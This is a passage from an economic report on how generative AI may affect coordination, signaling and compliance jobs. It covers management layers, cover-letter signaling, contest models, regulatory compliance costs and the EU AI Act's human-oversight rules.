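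If the department's managers mostly deal with difficult cases, 20 staff could refer as many cases to them as 40 did, and the firm would still need five managers with four direct reports each. If they mostly deal with people, through appraisals, leave and morale, 2.5 managers would be enough. Removing managers early would create a bottleneck in the first situation and save money in the second, but the occupational exposure score would be the same in both.

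### Time spent on coordination

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, provides the best experimental evidence on coordination time. It followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms gave a randomly chosen half of the workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs for e-mail, documents and video meetings. The researchers measured how the workers spent their time over six months but didn't see the content of the work.

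Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on e-mail. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours. Workers who used it in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many conversations as before and did more of their e-mail in blocks, which gave them almost four more hours of uninterrupted time a week.

Workers averaged 5.2 hours a week in video meetings, and the estimated effect of access to Copilot was an increase of about five minutes, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Even so, they used Copilot more in the meeting program than anywhere else, and *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, found that its most common use was summarizing meetings.

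Meeting time may have hardly changed because AI made meetings more useful, so people moved more work into them, such as brainstorming, which offset the time saved. Another plausible explanation is that workers can change how they handle their inboxes on their own but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. Dillon and colleagues favor the second explanation, partly because time in recurring meetings hardly changed either. Workers with Copilot were slightly more likely to arrive late to meetings or leave early, which they could do without asking anyone.

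If that is right, meetings might get shorter once whole teams have the tool. The experiment couldn't test this well because, for the median worker with access, only about 12% of close colleagues also had it. Workers with more such colleagues showed no clear difference, but even in that group the average share was 37%.

However, regular Copilot users finished documents with several contributors about 25% sooner, in roughly nine days instead of twelve, but showed no gain on documents they wrote alone. Keeping track of colleagues' edits is a kind of coordination, and AI seems to have helped with it.

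For a project coordinator, these results suggest that AI can reduce correspondence without reducing the time people spend reaching agreement. Across all workers with access, the time saved on e-mail was about 3% of a 40-hour week, which is unlikely to be enough for a firm to do without a coordinator. But the tool was an early version, the firms had volunteered, and the study didn't measure employment. Today's AI agents can do far more than summarize a meeting, so the experiment is better evidence about the obstacles to changing group habits than about how much time AI could save now.

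### Management layers at firms that adopt AI

Several studies have found that firms have fewer layers of management when they adopt AI. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, reconstructed the management layers of more than 3,100 US public firms from the online résumés of seven million employees. The average firm had ten layers, and firms had fewer after adopting AI. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* reports a similar pattern from before ChatGPT. At firms that invested in AI, the share of junior workers rose and the shares of middle managers and senior staff fell.

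These findings fit the prediction that AI reduces the need for managers, but counting management layers doesn't show whether AI took over coordination or the firm had fewer people to coordinate. In Farach's model, a firm with *N* workers and *S* direct reports per manager needs log *N* / log *S* layers, rounded up. A firm with 1,000 workers and eight direct reports per manager needs four layers. If AI lets each manager handle ten people, the firm needs three. It also needs three if managers still handle eight but the firm has shrunk to 500 workers.

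The share of managers is more informative. In the department with 40 staff, five of the 45 people were managers, or 11%. With 20 staff and 2.5 managers, the share is still 11%, although half the management jobs are gone. It falls to 9% only when each manager manages ten people. A falling share therefore suggests larger teams, but researchers who look only at shares will miss most of the management jobs lost in this example.

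The closest evidence on software that does coordination work comes from tools for assigning and tracking tasks. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* reports that firms adopting such tools hired fewer managers per non-manager than other firms, and listed fewer required skills for new managers. The paper interprets this as the tools reducing the need for supervision rather than helping each manager supervise more. These tools do much of the scheduling and progress tracking on O\*NET's list, so high exposure in that part of a manager's job may well lead to fewer jobs.

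Although some firms have cut management layers, US firms that adopted more AI between 2010 and 2022 also advertised more management jobs. Most of that period came before chatbots, when using AI often meant building a new team, so the finding may have little relevance to firms that simply buy an assistant.

Recent news reports describe cuts to management without isolating their cause. Nolan (2025), in *AI is already upending the corporate org chart*, names Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey among the companies removing management layers. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) reports that managers at small firms have had more direct reports since 2019, often because firms didn't replace managers who left. The trend began before ChatGPT, and Axios suggests that large technology companies are cutting managers mainly to save money while they spend heavily on AI. *The Human-AI Substitution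 Principle* (2026), a theoretical paper on which levels of a hierarchy AI could replace, warns against treating such reports as evidence that AI eliminated the jobs, since growth, restructuring and the wider economy also change the number of layers.

The flatter firms may also be coaching their junior staff less well, since coaching suffers when teams get larger, according to Fortune (2026). The article cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 75% of human resources leaders said managers were already overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities. The effects of weaker coaching take years to appear, so a firm could cut too many managers and still look efficient in the meantime.

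### AI agents as coordinators

Some people expect AI agents to do the coordinating. The consulting firm Deloitte argues that AI can continuously collect information from workflows, customer contacts and incidents and summarize it on demand, which would make management layers "optional, if not obsolete". Much of a middle manager's job has been to pass information up and decisions down, and if a system can read every project file, nobody has to relay what is in them. Manuel Hoffmann, an economist who studied how programmers use AI, also expects flatter hierarchies and less need for middle managers' tasks, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership, though that research covered only coding.

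The evidence for this view is indirect. The work-management tools and the savings on e-mail show that software can take over the routine part of coordination. Farach cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues that tests how well AI models choose between ways of continuing a piece of work. The models chose correctly 62% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21% of the time when it would emerge only after substantial further work. Coordinators often face the harder kind of choice, such as whether to wait for a late supplier or find another one. People find these choices hard too, and the benchmark doesn't show how a human coordinator would have scored.

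Coordinators also need authority. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* points out that organizations allocate authority and settle conflicts as well as process information, and argues that AI's ability to help with this doesn't mean it can replace the people who do it. An agent can propose that the electricians come before the plasterers, but if the plasterers refuse, someone has to be able to overrule them or offer them something in return. A firm could give an agent that power, but workers who lost out would probably appeal to a person. This suggests that AI is more likely to reduce the number of coordinators than to eliminate them.

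For now, AI is adding to some managers' work. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Adoption Is Overloading Your Middle Managers* reports from interviews that junior staff moved on to more interesting work, such as interpreting data, while their managers had to check AI output and coach people on top of their existing duties. In Farach's terms, each employee then needs more of a manager's time, at least temporarily, which makes it harder for managers to take on larger teams.

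Middle managers, who have the most to lose if AI takes over coordination, can also slow its adoption because they often decide whether a team uses it. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* describes an experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Those who watched a video about AI displacing workers were less willing to adopt or recommend AI, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The experiment measured stated intentions, and a senior executive can overrule a reluctant manager.

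A direct test would assign similar projects at random to human coordinators and AI agents, then compare delays, disputes and rework. The projects would have to run to completion, because a schedule that looks fine in the first month can fail later when two contractors arrive on the same day.

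## Jobs that signal status, effort or quality

The value of signaling work can depend on how hard it was to do, whereas a sound construction schedule is useful whoever drew it up. A personal letter shows that someone took the time to write it, but it stops showing that once a machine can write a thousand in an hour. An exposure score measures only whether a model could write the letter, not whether the letter would still be a sign of effort.

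### Why a signal has to cost something

The standard theory of signaling comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). An employer can't see how productive applicants are but can see their education. In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Education doesn't change what they are worth, but each unit of it costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, counting time and strain as well as money.

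Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *t* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants go without education if 1 > 2 − *t*, so *t* > 1. The more productive ones get it if 2 − *t*/2 > 1, so *t* < 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get educated, so the employer is right to trust the signal.

The signal can still leave everyone worse off. At a threshold of 1.5, the more productive applicants keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and the others get 1. If the two groups were the same size and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5.

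The same model applies if "education" means effort put into a written application. If AI cut everyone's costs to a tenth, the threshold would have to lie between 10 and 20. The signal would still work, but applicants would have to produce ten times as much of it for the same total cost. If AI instead made the cost the same for everyone, no threshold could separate the two groups, because whatever was worthwhile for one would be worthwhile for the other. The 2023 rubric doesn't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't measure which workers save the most time.

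### Text that shows effort

Cover letters are the best-studied example. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between 2021 and mid-2024 on Freelancer.com, where employers hire freelancers for short jobs. Applicants submit a price and a short written proposal. A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they responded to the specific job.

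Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. The average applicant spent only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal, so employers weren't paying for fine writing. But applicants who spent longer got higher scores and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

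By 2024 the same improvement in score was worth only $15. Proposals from the website's own AI writing tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among these, those that took longer scored lower. The time an applicant spent still predicted a five-star rating, but employers can't see that time, and the score no longer predicted the rating.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of that tool in April 2023. They measured tailoring by the overlap in keywords between the cover letter and the job post. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%. The drop was 70% for letters written with the tool and 36% for other letters. Some of the other letters may have come from ChatGPT, but employers couldn't see who had used AI, so people who still wrote their own letters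 probably also lost part of the benefit of tailoring. Workers who had written generic letters improved the most, and in Spence's model that kind of change weakens a signal the most.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals give employers no information. Employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fall by 5%. Able workers lose out partly because they tend to have higher costs and can't compete on price. In the real market, proposals kept some of their value, and Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or pay in the five months after the tool's launch. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites research in which applicants' access to ChatGPT made screening moderately less accurate, by 4 to 9%.

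#### What employers use instead

Employers on Freelancer.com relied more on applicants' records after ChatGPT. They valued a one standard deviation better reputation score as much as a $28 lower bid before ChatGPT and a $46 lower bid afterward. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22%. But reputation is a poor replacement, because newcomers don't have one, and together with the other characteristics employers can see, it explains only about 3% of the variation in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimate. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), a theoretical paper, implies that better screening rules won't help much, because the best ones select nearly the same people as hiring on observable qualities alone.

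Recruiters may still value human writing when they know applicants have AI. In two field experiments, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models gave more credit to good letters written by people.

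Outside freelancing, employers have moved toward live contact with candidates. In *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), hiring professionals said that candidates' explanations of their own work are hard to fake, even with AI. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. More than half of the employers had added an extra human interview, according to *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026). *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) reports that hiring now takes longer, although applying is quicker.

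Some written signals don't depend on how much effort the writing took. In *AI is killing the cover letter* (Knowledge at Wharton), Wharton economist Judd Kessler argues that a recommendation keeps its value even if AI drafts it, because a former employer is still vouching for the candidate. In an experiment he ran with Sara Heller, young people who received a recommendation from their summer-job supervisor had 4.5% higher employment over the next year.

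#### Writers and recruiters

Exposure scores probably understate the risk to people who write applications, bids or cold pitches for a living. The scores count the drafting that a model can do, but not the effect on the rest of the work when readers stop treating a well-tailored text as a signal. That effect matters less for a publicist who pitches to editors she has known for years. Galdin and Silbert's Freelancer.com evidence comes from small coding jobs, where over 99.9% of applicants had never worked for the employer before.

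A recruiter's exposure score is more likely to be too high. Raters will tend to call the job exposed because reading applications is text work. But the average coding job on Freelancer.com drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterward, and where employers add interviews, somebody has to conduct them. Software may soon do that instead. *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes software taking on this work, and about two-fifths of Greenhouse's respondents said AI interviews had helped them find strong candidates they might have missed.

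### Staff who show an employer's standing

A receptionist or personal assistant can impress visitors in addition to doing other work, while Graeber's "flunkies" do little except impress people. Spence mentions status only in a footnote, as something else that education might signal. But his condition for signaling also applies to these jobs, because the display has to be easier to afford for employers who really have the status.

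Suppose a receptionist costs $40,000 a year. A law firm with 2,000 client visits a year pays $20 per visit, and a firm with 200 visits pays $200. Having a receptionist therefore suggests that a firm is busy. If software can greet visitors for $1,000 a year, both firms can afford it, so clients can't use it to tell which firm is busy. The busy firm might keep its receptionist because the higher cost still suggests that it has many clients.

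This argument gives more reason to expect that law firms will keep signaling success than that they will keep receptionists, because clients could take some other expense, such as a good address, as the sign. In Spence's example, any threshold between 1 and 2 works, and which one prevails depends on what the employer happens to believe. The signs of a successful law firm are also partly a convention. If successful firms stop employing receptionists, clients will stop drawing conclusions from an empty front desk.

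If clients paid more, or came back more often, when a person served them although a machine could, that would be good evidence that a human presence keeps its value. Such evidence is scarce, and the nearest comes from hiring. In *The cover letter is obsolete in job applications* (Kragh, 2026), Karen Modesta Olsen, a professor at the Norwegian business school NHH who interviewed recruiters, says that a fully AI-driven process sends applicants a "very negative" signal. Kessler argues that applicants can still show interest by taking someone out for coffee, because they can't use that hour for anything else. Neither observation shows what paying clients would do, since applicants don't pay for their interviews and a firm may accept annoying them.

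How much a job signals status probably depends a good deal on whether outsiders can see the person doing it. Goldberg's *Will A.I. Kill Meaningless Jobs?* describes Kelly Eden, who drafted e-mails for the owner of a chocolate company at 50 cents a word until he switched to ChatGPT. If the people who got his e-mails didn't know she existed, hiring her couldn't add to his standing. Visitors can see an assistant who sits outside an executive's door, but much of the assistant's work, such as keeping the diary and answering mail, happens out of their sight.

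Employers may also remove human contact that customers value. Goldberg cites the sociologist Allison Pugh, who found that grocery clerks lost meaningful conversations with customers when stores installed self-checkouts. The clerks understood that managers didn't treat those conversations as a priority.

An exposure score based on answering calls and booking appointments is probably too high for a receptionist whom visitors see. It may be about right for an assistant who works out of sight, but scores based on O\*NET can't separate the two within one occupation. A score can also be too low, since greeting people in person would count as unexposed under the 2023 rubric, yet a change in fashion could end the job without any improvement in AI. One way to test whether presence matters would be to check whether receptionists keep their jobs longer in private clinics and law firms, which clients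 visit, than in back offices with the same exposure score.

### Contests between rivals

Marketing and lobbying are often contests, in which a firm benefits from its effort only if that effort exceeds a rival's. The workers Graeber calls "goons" work in contests like these. The Tullock contest, a simple model, shows how spending changes when persuasion becomes cheaper.

Two firms compete for a contract worth $1 million. They produce *x*₁ and *x*₂ pieces of persuasion, such as ads or briefings, and every piece costs *c*. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total output, so the first firm's expected profit is

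1,000,000 × *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *c* × *x*₁

It adds pieces until the next one brings in only what it costs:

1,000,000 × *x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *c*

The firms are alike, so both choose the same output *x*, and the condition becomes 1,000,000/(4*x*) = *c*. Each firm therefore spends *c* × *x* = $250,000, whatever a piece costs. At $1,000 a piece, each firm produces 250 pieces. If AI halves the cost per piece, each produces 500 and still wins half the time.

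Neither firm ends up gaining from the cheaper tool, but each has a strong reason to adopt it first. The table applies the same model to four situations.

| Situation | Pieces per firm | Spending per firm | Total spending | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, $1,000 a piece | 250 | $250,000 | $500,000 | 1/2 each |
| Only the first firm pays $500 | 444 and 222 | $222,000 | $444,000 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
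| Both firms pay $500 | 500 | $250,000 | $500,000 | 1/2 each |
| Four firms, all paying $500 | 375 | $187,500 | $750,000 | 1/4 each |

If only one firm adopts the tool, its expected profit rises from $250,000 to about $444,000 and its rival's falls to about $111,000, so the rival has to adopt it too. If the tool also lets smaller firms enter the contest, total spending rises even though each firm spends less.

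Employment can fall even when spending stays the same, because money can move from staff to software. Suppose each firm buys 250 pieces, and each piece takes ten hours of work at $100 an hour, for a total of 2,500 hours. If AI halves the hours per piece and costs almost nothing, the same budget buys 500 pieces, which still take 2,500 hours, and nobody loses a job. If each piece instead takes three hours of work plus $200 of software, the budget still buys 500 pieces, but they take only 1,500 hours, a 40% drop in staff time.

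Even the steady budget depends on the model's assumptions. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a more general formula for the share of the prize that equal rivals spend between them:

(1/γ) × (*N* − 1)/*N*

*N* is the number of rivals, and γ measures how steeply costs rise with output. In the example above, every piece costs the same, so γ is 1 and the two firms spend half the prize. If good ideas get harder to find as a team produces more, γ might be 2, and the firms would spend a quarter of it, or $250,000 in total. If AI removed this difficulty, their spending would double.

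*Success functions in large contests* (2024) includes a model with many contestants in which luck affects who wins and the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. In this model, halving the cost of effort doubles what contestants spend on it. Contestants also spend a larger share of the prize when the prize is larger.

Spending would fall if audiences responded to a flood of marketing the way employers responded to tailored proposals. If buyers began awarding half of such contracts on price or past performance, regardless of what sellers said, persuasion could win only half as much of the prize. Each firm's budget in the simple model would then also halve, to $125,000.

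Exposure scores are more often wrong as job forecasts for work that competes with rivals' work, such as publicity, than for work like proofreading. Human raters gave publicists very high scores in 2023, and a model may well halve the time many of their tasks take. But if a firm halves its team while a rival using the same model keeps everyone, the firm will produce half as much as the rival. For such jobs, the score overstates job losses as long as people do most of the work on each piece, and it becomes more accurate as software takes a larger share of the budget.

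### Fewer of these jobs, or more?

People who expect AI to remove signaling jobs usually base this on the tasks the jobs involve. Goldberg's examples are executive assistants, because software can handle their scheduling and e-mail, and telemarketers, because chatbots can replace them without being upset by rude customers. Simon Johnson, an economist at MIT, told Goldberg that the loss would matter even if Graeber was right about such jobs, because it would hollow out the middle class.

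An essay in Compact takes the opposite view, based on why employers create these jobs. It argues that much office work was simple enough to automate long before language models existed, and that pointless jobs are themselves a response to automation. The essay overstates what older software could do, since it couldn't write a tailored pitch. But it raises a problem for exposure scores, because if employers kept paying people for work that cheap programs could already do, they may keep doing so when better programs are available.

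Goldberg also describes Brad Wang, a software engineer who spent 15 months at Google on a project his superiors knew would never launch. As far as he could tell, code like that only helped his bosses get promoted. He expects automating such code to make engineers more creative about seeking promotion. This resembles the contest model, with promotion as the prize and engineers writing more code when it takes less effort.

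The multiplying view is more convincing for contests like this than for Eden's e-mails, because a firm has a reason to produce more when its rival does, and Eden's client had no such reason. But the new jobs may be different ones. David Autor, an economist at MIT, expects companies to hire "A.I. babysitters" to edit what AI writes and catch what it makes up, and he thinks they will be bored. The number a marketing department needs depends on how carefully it checks its output, which has grown from 250 pieces to 500. A firm that mainly wants to match its rival's volume may not check carefully.

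## Jobs that exist to meet rules and outside expectations

Unlike a marketing team, which decides how many ads to make, a compliance department usually can't choose how many reports to write, because a law, an auditor or a large customer sets the requirement. The future of compliance jobs therefore depends on what outsiders expect from an organization. Sociologists have studied these expectations since the 1970s.

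### Structures that outsiders expect

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations keep adding departments and procedures that do little for the work itself because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as the proper way to run an organization. An organization that adopts them gains legitimacy, which helps it get resources and survive. A bus company, for instance, has to serve its required routes even if hardly anyone rides.

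General rules often fit daily work badly, so organizations keep the official structure but let people work differently in practice. Sociologists call this decoupling. Managers in such organizations inspect little of the work, and everyone assumes in good faith that the others are doing their jobs.

In Spence's model, a signal stops working when everyone can produce it equally easily, but the structures that Meyer and Rowan describe don't have to be hard to produce. A safety policy gives a firm legitimacy because people think a proper firm has one, so it may keep its value even if a model writes it in a minute. Outsiders may also expect a safety department with a head and a budget. In that case, the firm would still have a reason to keep the department even if a model wrote all of its documents.

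In their 1983 article *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell explained why organizations in the same field grow alike. Governments and powerful customers impose requirements, managers who are unsure what to do copy successful competitors, and professionals with similar training bring similar ideas to every employer. Automating paperwork wouldn't remove these pressures, and it would make them easier to give in to. For example, a bank whose competitors all publish a policy on climate risk could produce its own in a few hours.

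Employers copying one another could also make staffing change suddenly. As long as well-regarded banks keep large compliance departments, a bank that cuts its own looks reckless. Once a few well-regarded banks have made cuts, others can cite them as a precedent. The exposure score for compliance jobs would be the same before and after the cuts.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly examine an organization's systems of control instead of the work itself, so organizations learn to produce records that are easy to audit. When an audit fails to catch a scandal, the usual response is more auditing. If AI makes perfect records very easy to produce, auditors will learn less from them. They could respond by visiting sites and questioning staff, which requires people, or by asking for even more records.

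Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. An organization may adopt a policy without practicing it, or it may practice the policy faithfully even though this does little for the supposed goal. They argue that growing demands for accountability and transparency push organizations to do what they have promised, which makes the second kind more important.

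A firm that has an anti-bribery policy but never practices it employs someone to write the policy and perhaps nobody to enforce it, so an AI model could do most of the work. A firm that does practice its policy sends every employee on a yearly course, collects the certificates and follows up with latecomers. This takes much more staff time, and a model could take over a good part of it. Nobody knows whether the course prevents bribery, so nobody would notice if the automated version were worse at this.

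### How much work goes into compliance

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated what firms pay their own staff to follow government rules. They used O\*NET's task statements, as most exposure scores do. They searched 19,636 tasks for "regulation," "regulations" and "regulatory," and then for 34 less reliable keywords, such as "statutes." They read the matches and removed mistakes, such as tasks in which "codes" meant computer code, which left 829 tasks. They gave each task a value between 0 and 1, with lower values for tasks that had less reliable keywords or several purposes.

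An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' values, weighted by each task's importance. Compliance officers have the highest score, 0.343, which Trebbi and colleagues interpret as 34.3% of working hours spent on regulatory work. One reason it isn't higher is that the category includes environmental inspectors, who also repair equipment. Lawyers score 0.204, chefs 0.134 and crossing guards 0.119. About a third of occupations involve some regulatory work.

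The researchers then combined these scores with government data on about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014:

RegIndex = 100 × Σ*ⱼ* (score*ⱼ* × wages*ⱼ*) / Σ*ⱼ* wages*ⱼ*

Here wages*ⱼ* is the firm's total wages for occupation *j*. If a firm spends $200,000 on compliance officers and $800,000 on staff with no regulatory tasks, its RegIndex is 100 × 0.343 × 200,000 / 1,000,000, or about 6.9% of wages.

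The average firm spent 1.34% of its wages on regulatory tasks, or 3.33% under a broader definition that gives every regulatory task full weight and includes tax compliance. Firms with about 500 employees spent the largest share, 47% more than the smallest firms and 18% more than the largest. Small firms are exempt from many rules, while the largest can afford specialists who handle compliance for the whole firm.

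Compliance staffing also changed when regulations changed. After a 2009 law tightened credit card rules, card issuers' RegIndex rose by 0.42 percentage points relative to similar lenders. After a 2005 law loosened rules for oil and gas producers, the producers' RegIndex fell by 0.52 points relative to comparable industries. Exposure scores can't be used to predict such changes in the law, which may matter more for some compliance jobs than what language models can do.

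The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has extended the method to more recent years. It estimates that regulatory tasks accounted for 4.2% of US wages in 2024, about $521 billion, up from 4.0% in 2012 (Andrews, Duran-Franch and Turban, 2025, *Time for a regulatory reset?*). In Europe, their share of employment rose from 3.7% in 2011 to 3.9% in 2023. In Australia, their share of wages stayed at about 4.5% (Andrews, Turban and Tyros, 2026, *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*). The levels depend heavily on definitions, since the narrow version of RegIndex was only 1.59% for the whole US economy in 2014. The direction is more informative, because compliance work's share of US pay didn't shrink over two decades of improving office software.

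#### Joining compliance tasks to exposure scores

Since both measures start from O\*NET, a researcher could combine them task by task. The compliance officer in the earlier example has ten equally weighted tasks and a beta of 0.6. Suppose six of them count as regulatory: warning violators (E1), the four tasks that need added software (E2), and visiting premises (E0). Their beta is (1 + 4 × 0.5 + 0) / 6 = 0.5. The other four are reports, letters, complaint records and acting as a confidential contact, with a beta of 3/4 = 0.75. This officer's regulatory tasks are therefore less exposed on average than the other four, which are mostly paperwork.

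The 2023 ratings suggest that compliance paperwork is about as exposed as any work can be. The website Singulariki groups the rated tasks by type of activity. All 11 tasks under *Maintain regulatory or compliance documentation* were rated E1 or E2, as were all 12 under *Prepare reports related to compliance matters* and 22 of the 23 under *Advise others on legal or regulatory compliance matters*. Anthropic's records show people using Claude for ten of the advice tasks but for only one task in each of the other two groups. Compliance staff may write their reports without AI, or their conversations may be counted under another occupation's writing tasks. Either way, employers can't use a rating that nearly every compliance task shares to identify which compliance jobs are at risk.

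Adding wage data would show who does the exposed work. Trebbi and colleagues found that large firms rely more on compliance specialists. If AI halved the time a report takes, a large firm might need fewer specialists, while a restaurant chef who does the same report once a month would save only an hour, even though the exposure would be identical. The combined measure would still leave out work that firms buy from outside lawyers and accountants, because RegIndex excludes it.

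### When the law requires a person

A high exposure score can overstate the risk to a job that rules require someone to hold. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required public bodies, and companies whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or sensitive data, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises on the rules, monitors whether the organization follows them and deals with the regulator. A language model could speed up much of this work, but the organization would still have to appoint an officer.

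The GDPR lets a group of companies share one data protection officer, who can be an outside contractor. If a contractor who serves 20 firms can serve 40 with AI, half as many contractors can keep the same firms compliant. Demand for officers may also fall if the law is narrowed. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) records that in January 2026 Germany wanted to exempt small and medium-sized firms and low-risk data processing from the regulation where possible.

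*Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) rates O\*NET tasks for this kind of barrier. It uses three language models to classify who may do each task and whether the restriction also prevents a qualified person from using AI. The last column shows the authors' own guesses about how long each barrier will last.

| Barrier | What enforces it | Example | Time to erode |
|---|---|---|---|
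| Social norm | Customers' objections | Jobs where customers prefer a person | Months to 3 years |
| Professional standard | The profession, through lost credentials or liability | Competence standards for medical diagnosis | 3–5 years |
| Statute | The government | Prescribing controlled drugs | 5–15 years |
| Moral agency | The act itself requires a person | Sworn testimony | Decades |

They estimate that 40.2% of US working time goes to tasks that current AI can handle and that involve no physical work and no professional or legal barrier. Another 19.6% is "blocked" by one of the last three barriers in the table, nearly all of it by professional standards or statutes. That figure probably includes work that AI already helps with. In one example, a doctor can use AI to help read scans because the law restricts who makes the diagnosis, not which tools they use. The task is then moved down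 to "professional standard," which still counts as blocked.

Employment can fall even where the license survives, because each licensed person can handle more cases. In India, for example, only a chartered accountant can certify a company's accounts, although AI can draft the numbers, according to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026). Suppose an audit takes 80 hours of preparation by junior staff and 20 hours of review by the accountant who signs. AI cuts the preparation to 40 hours, but the review rises to 30 hours because the drafts need more checking. Over 20 audits, the juniors' time falls from 1,600 hours to 800 and the signer's rises from 400 to 600. The rule protects the signer's job and may create work for more signers, but it doesn't protect the juniors' jobs. An average exposure score for accountants doesn't show this difference. If firms cut junior jobs, fewer people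 will have the experience to sign audits in ten years.

### Someone to answer for the result

Some regulators and clients want a person they can fine, sue or dismiss. An exposure score will be too high for a job whose value comes partly from this accountability, because a model can write a report but can't lose a professional license if the report is wrong. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* argues that when AI systems carry out whole workflows in regulated settings, clear points of human approval may become more important.

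A person can be accountable for work without checking it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who signed the filing hadn't done the research or read the cases. The judge didn't object to lawyers using AI, but the rules make whoever signs responsible for accuracy. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A firm could keep a few people in jobs like this at low cost.

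The EU's AI Act tries to prevent people from approving AI output without properly checking it in uses that the act treats as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 14 of the act requires more than the presence of a human. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The paper cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, which suggests that even trained people may approve output they should reject.

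How many jobs the human oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act protects depends on how regulators interpret it. Suppose a bank's system scores 1,000 loan applications a day and a person needs eight minutes to review each one properly. One person can review 60 in an eight-hour day, so reviewing them all would take about 17 people. If the bank only needs someone who can step in when a score looks wrong, one or two may be enough. The smaller number seems closer to the wording of Article 14, which is about the ability to override, but it would leave most decisions without a human check.

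The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for credit scoring, hiring and similar uses on August 2, 2026, but in July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose stated reason is that late technical standards and slow national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. The high-risk rules now start on December 2, 2027 for these uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The amending law entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A compliance team that hired for the original deadline may have had little to do.

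The EU has also withdrawn a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027, whether human oversight is real will depend mostly on contracts. Contracts can also affect jobs by moving responsibility from a person to a company. If an AI vendor agrees to pay when a compliance report is wrong, some clients may stop caring whether an employee signed it. Regulators are less likely to accept that, because they would still need to know whom to question.

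### Cheaper reports and more of them

A regulator that knows reports take less time to write may ask for more of them. For example, a firm might spend 12 hours on each quarterly report, or 48 hours a year. If AI cuts the time to five hours per report and the regulator starts asking for one every month, the firm will spend 60 hours a year.

The Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* summarizes research by Joseph Kalmenovitz, who estimated that people spent 292 billion hours on 2.24 trillion forms for US federal regulators between 1980 and 2020. That is about eight minutes per form, and the total equals 3.2% of all working hours in an average year. When the typical form is already short, a modest increase in the number of forms can cancel much of the time AI saves on each one.

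Firms may also send more reports than regulators ask for. In a model the economist Előd Takáts published in 2011, banks report suspicious payments to the government. If fines for missing a criminal are high, banks protect themselves by reporting harmless customers too, which makes real suspicions harder to find. If AI made reports cheaper to write, banks would lose one of their few remaining reasons to hold back. The banks or the agency that receives the reports might then need more staff to check them, unless software does that too.

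The argument has limits, because regulators and politicians also hear complaints about red tape. In the OECD's survey, business organizations named regulatory requirements as firms' biggest challenge, ahead of finding skilled workers. The EU's 2026 amendments simplify documentation for smaller firms. If governments decide that machine-written reports are worthless and abolish them, the people who prepare them could lose their jobs for political reasons, regardless of their exposure scores.

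### Documents that nobody reads
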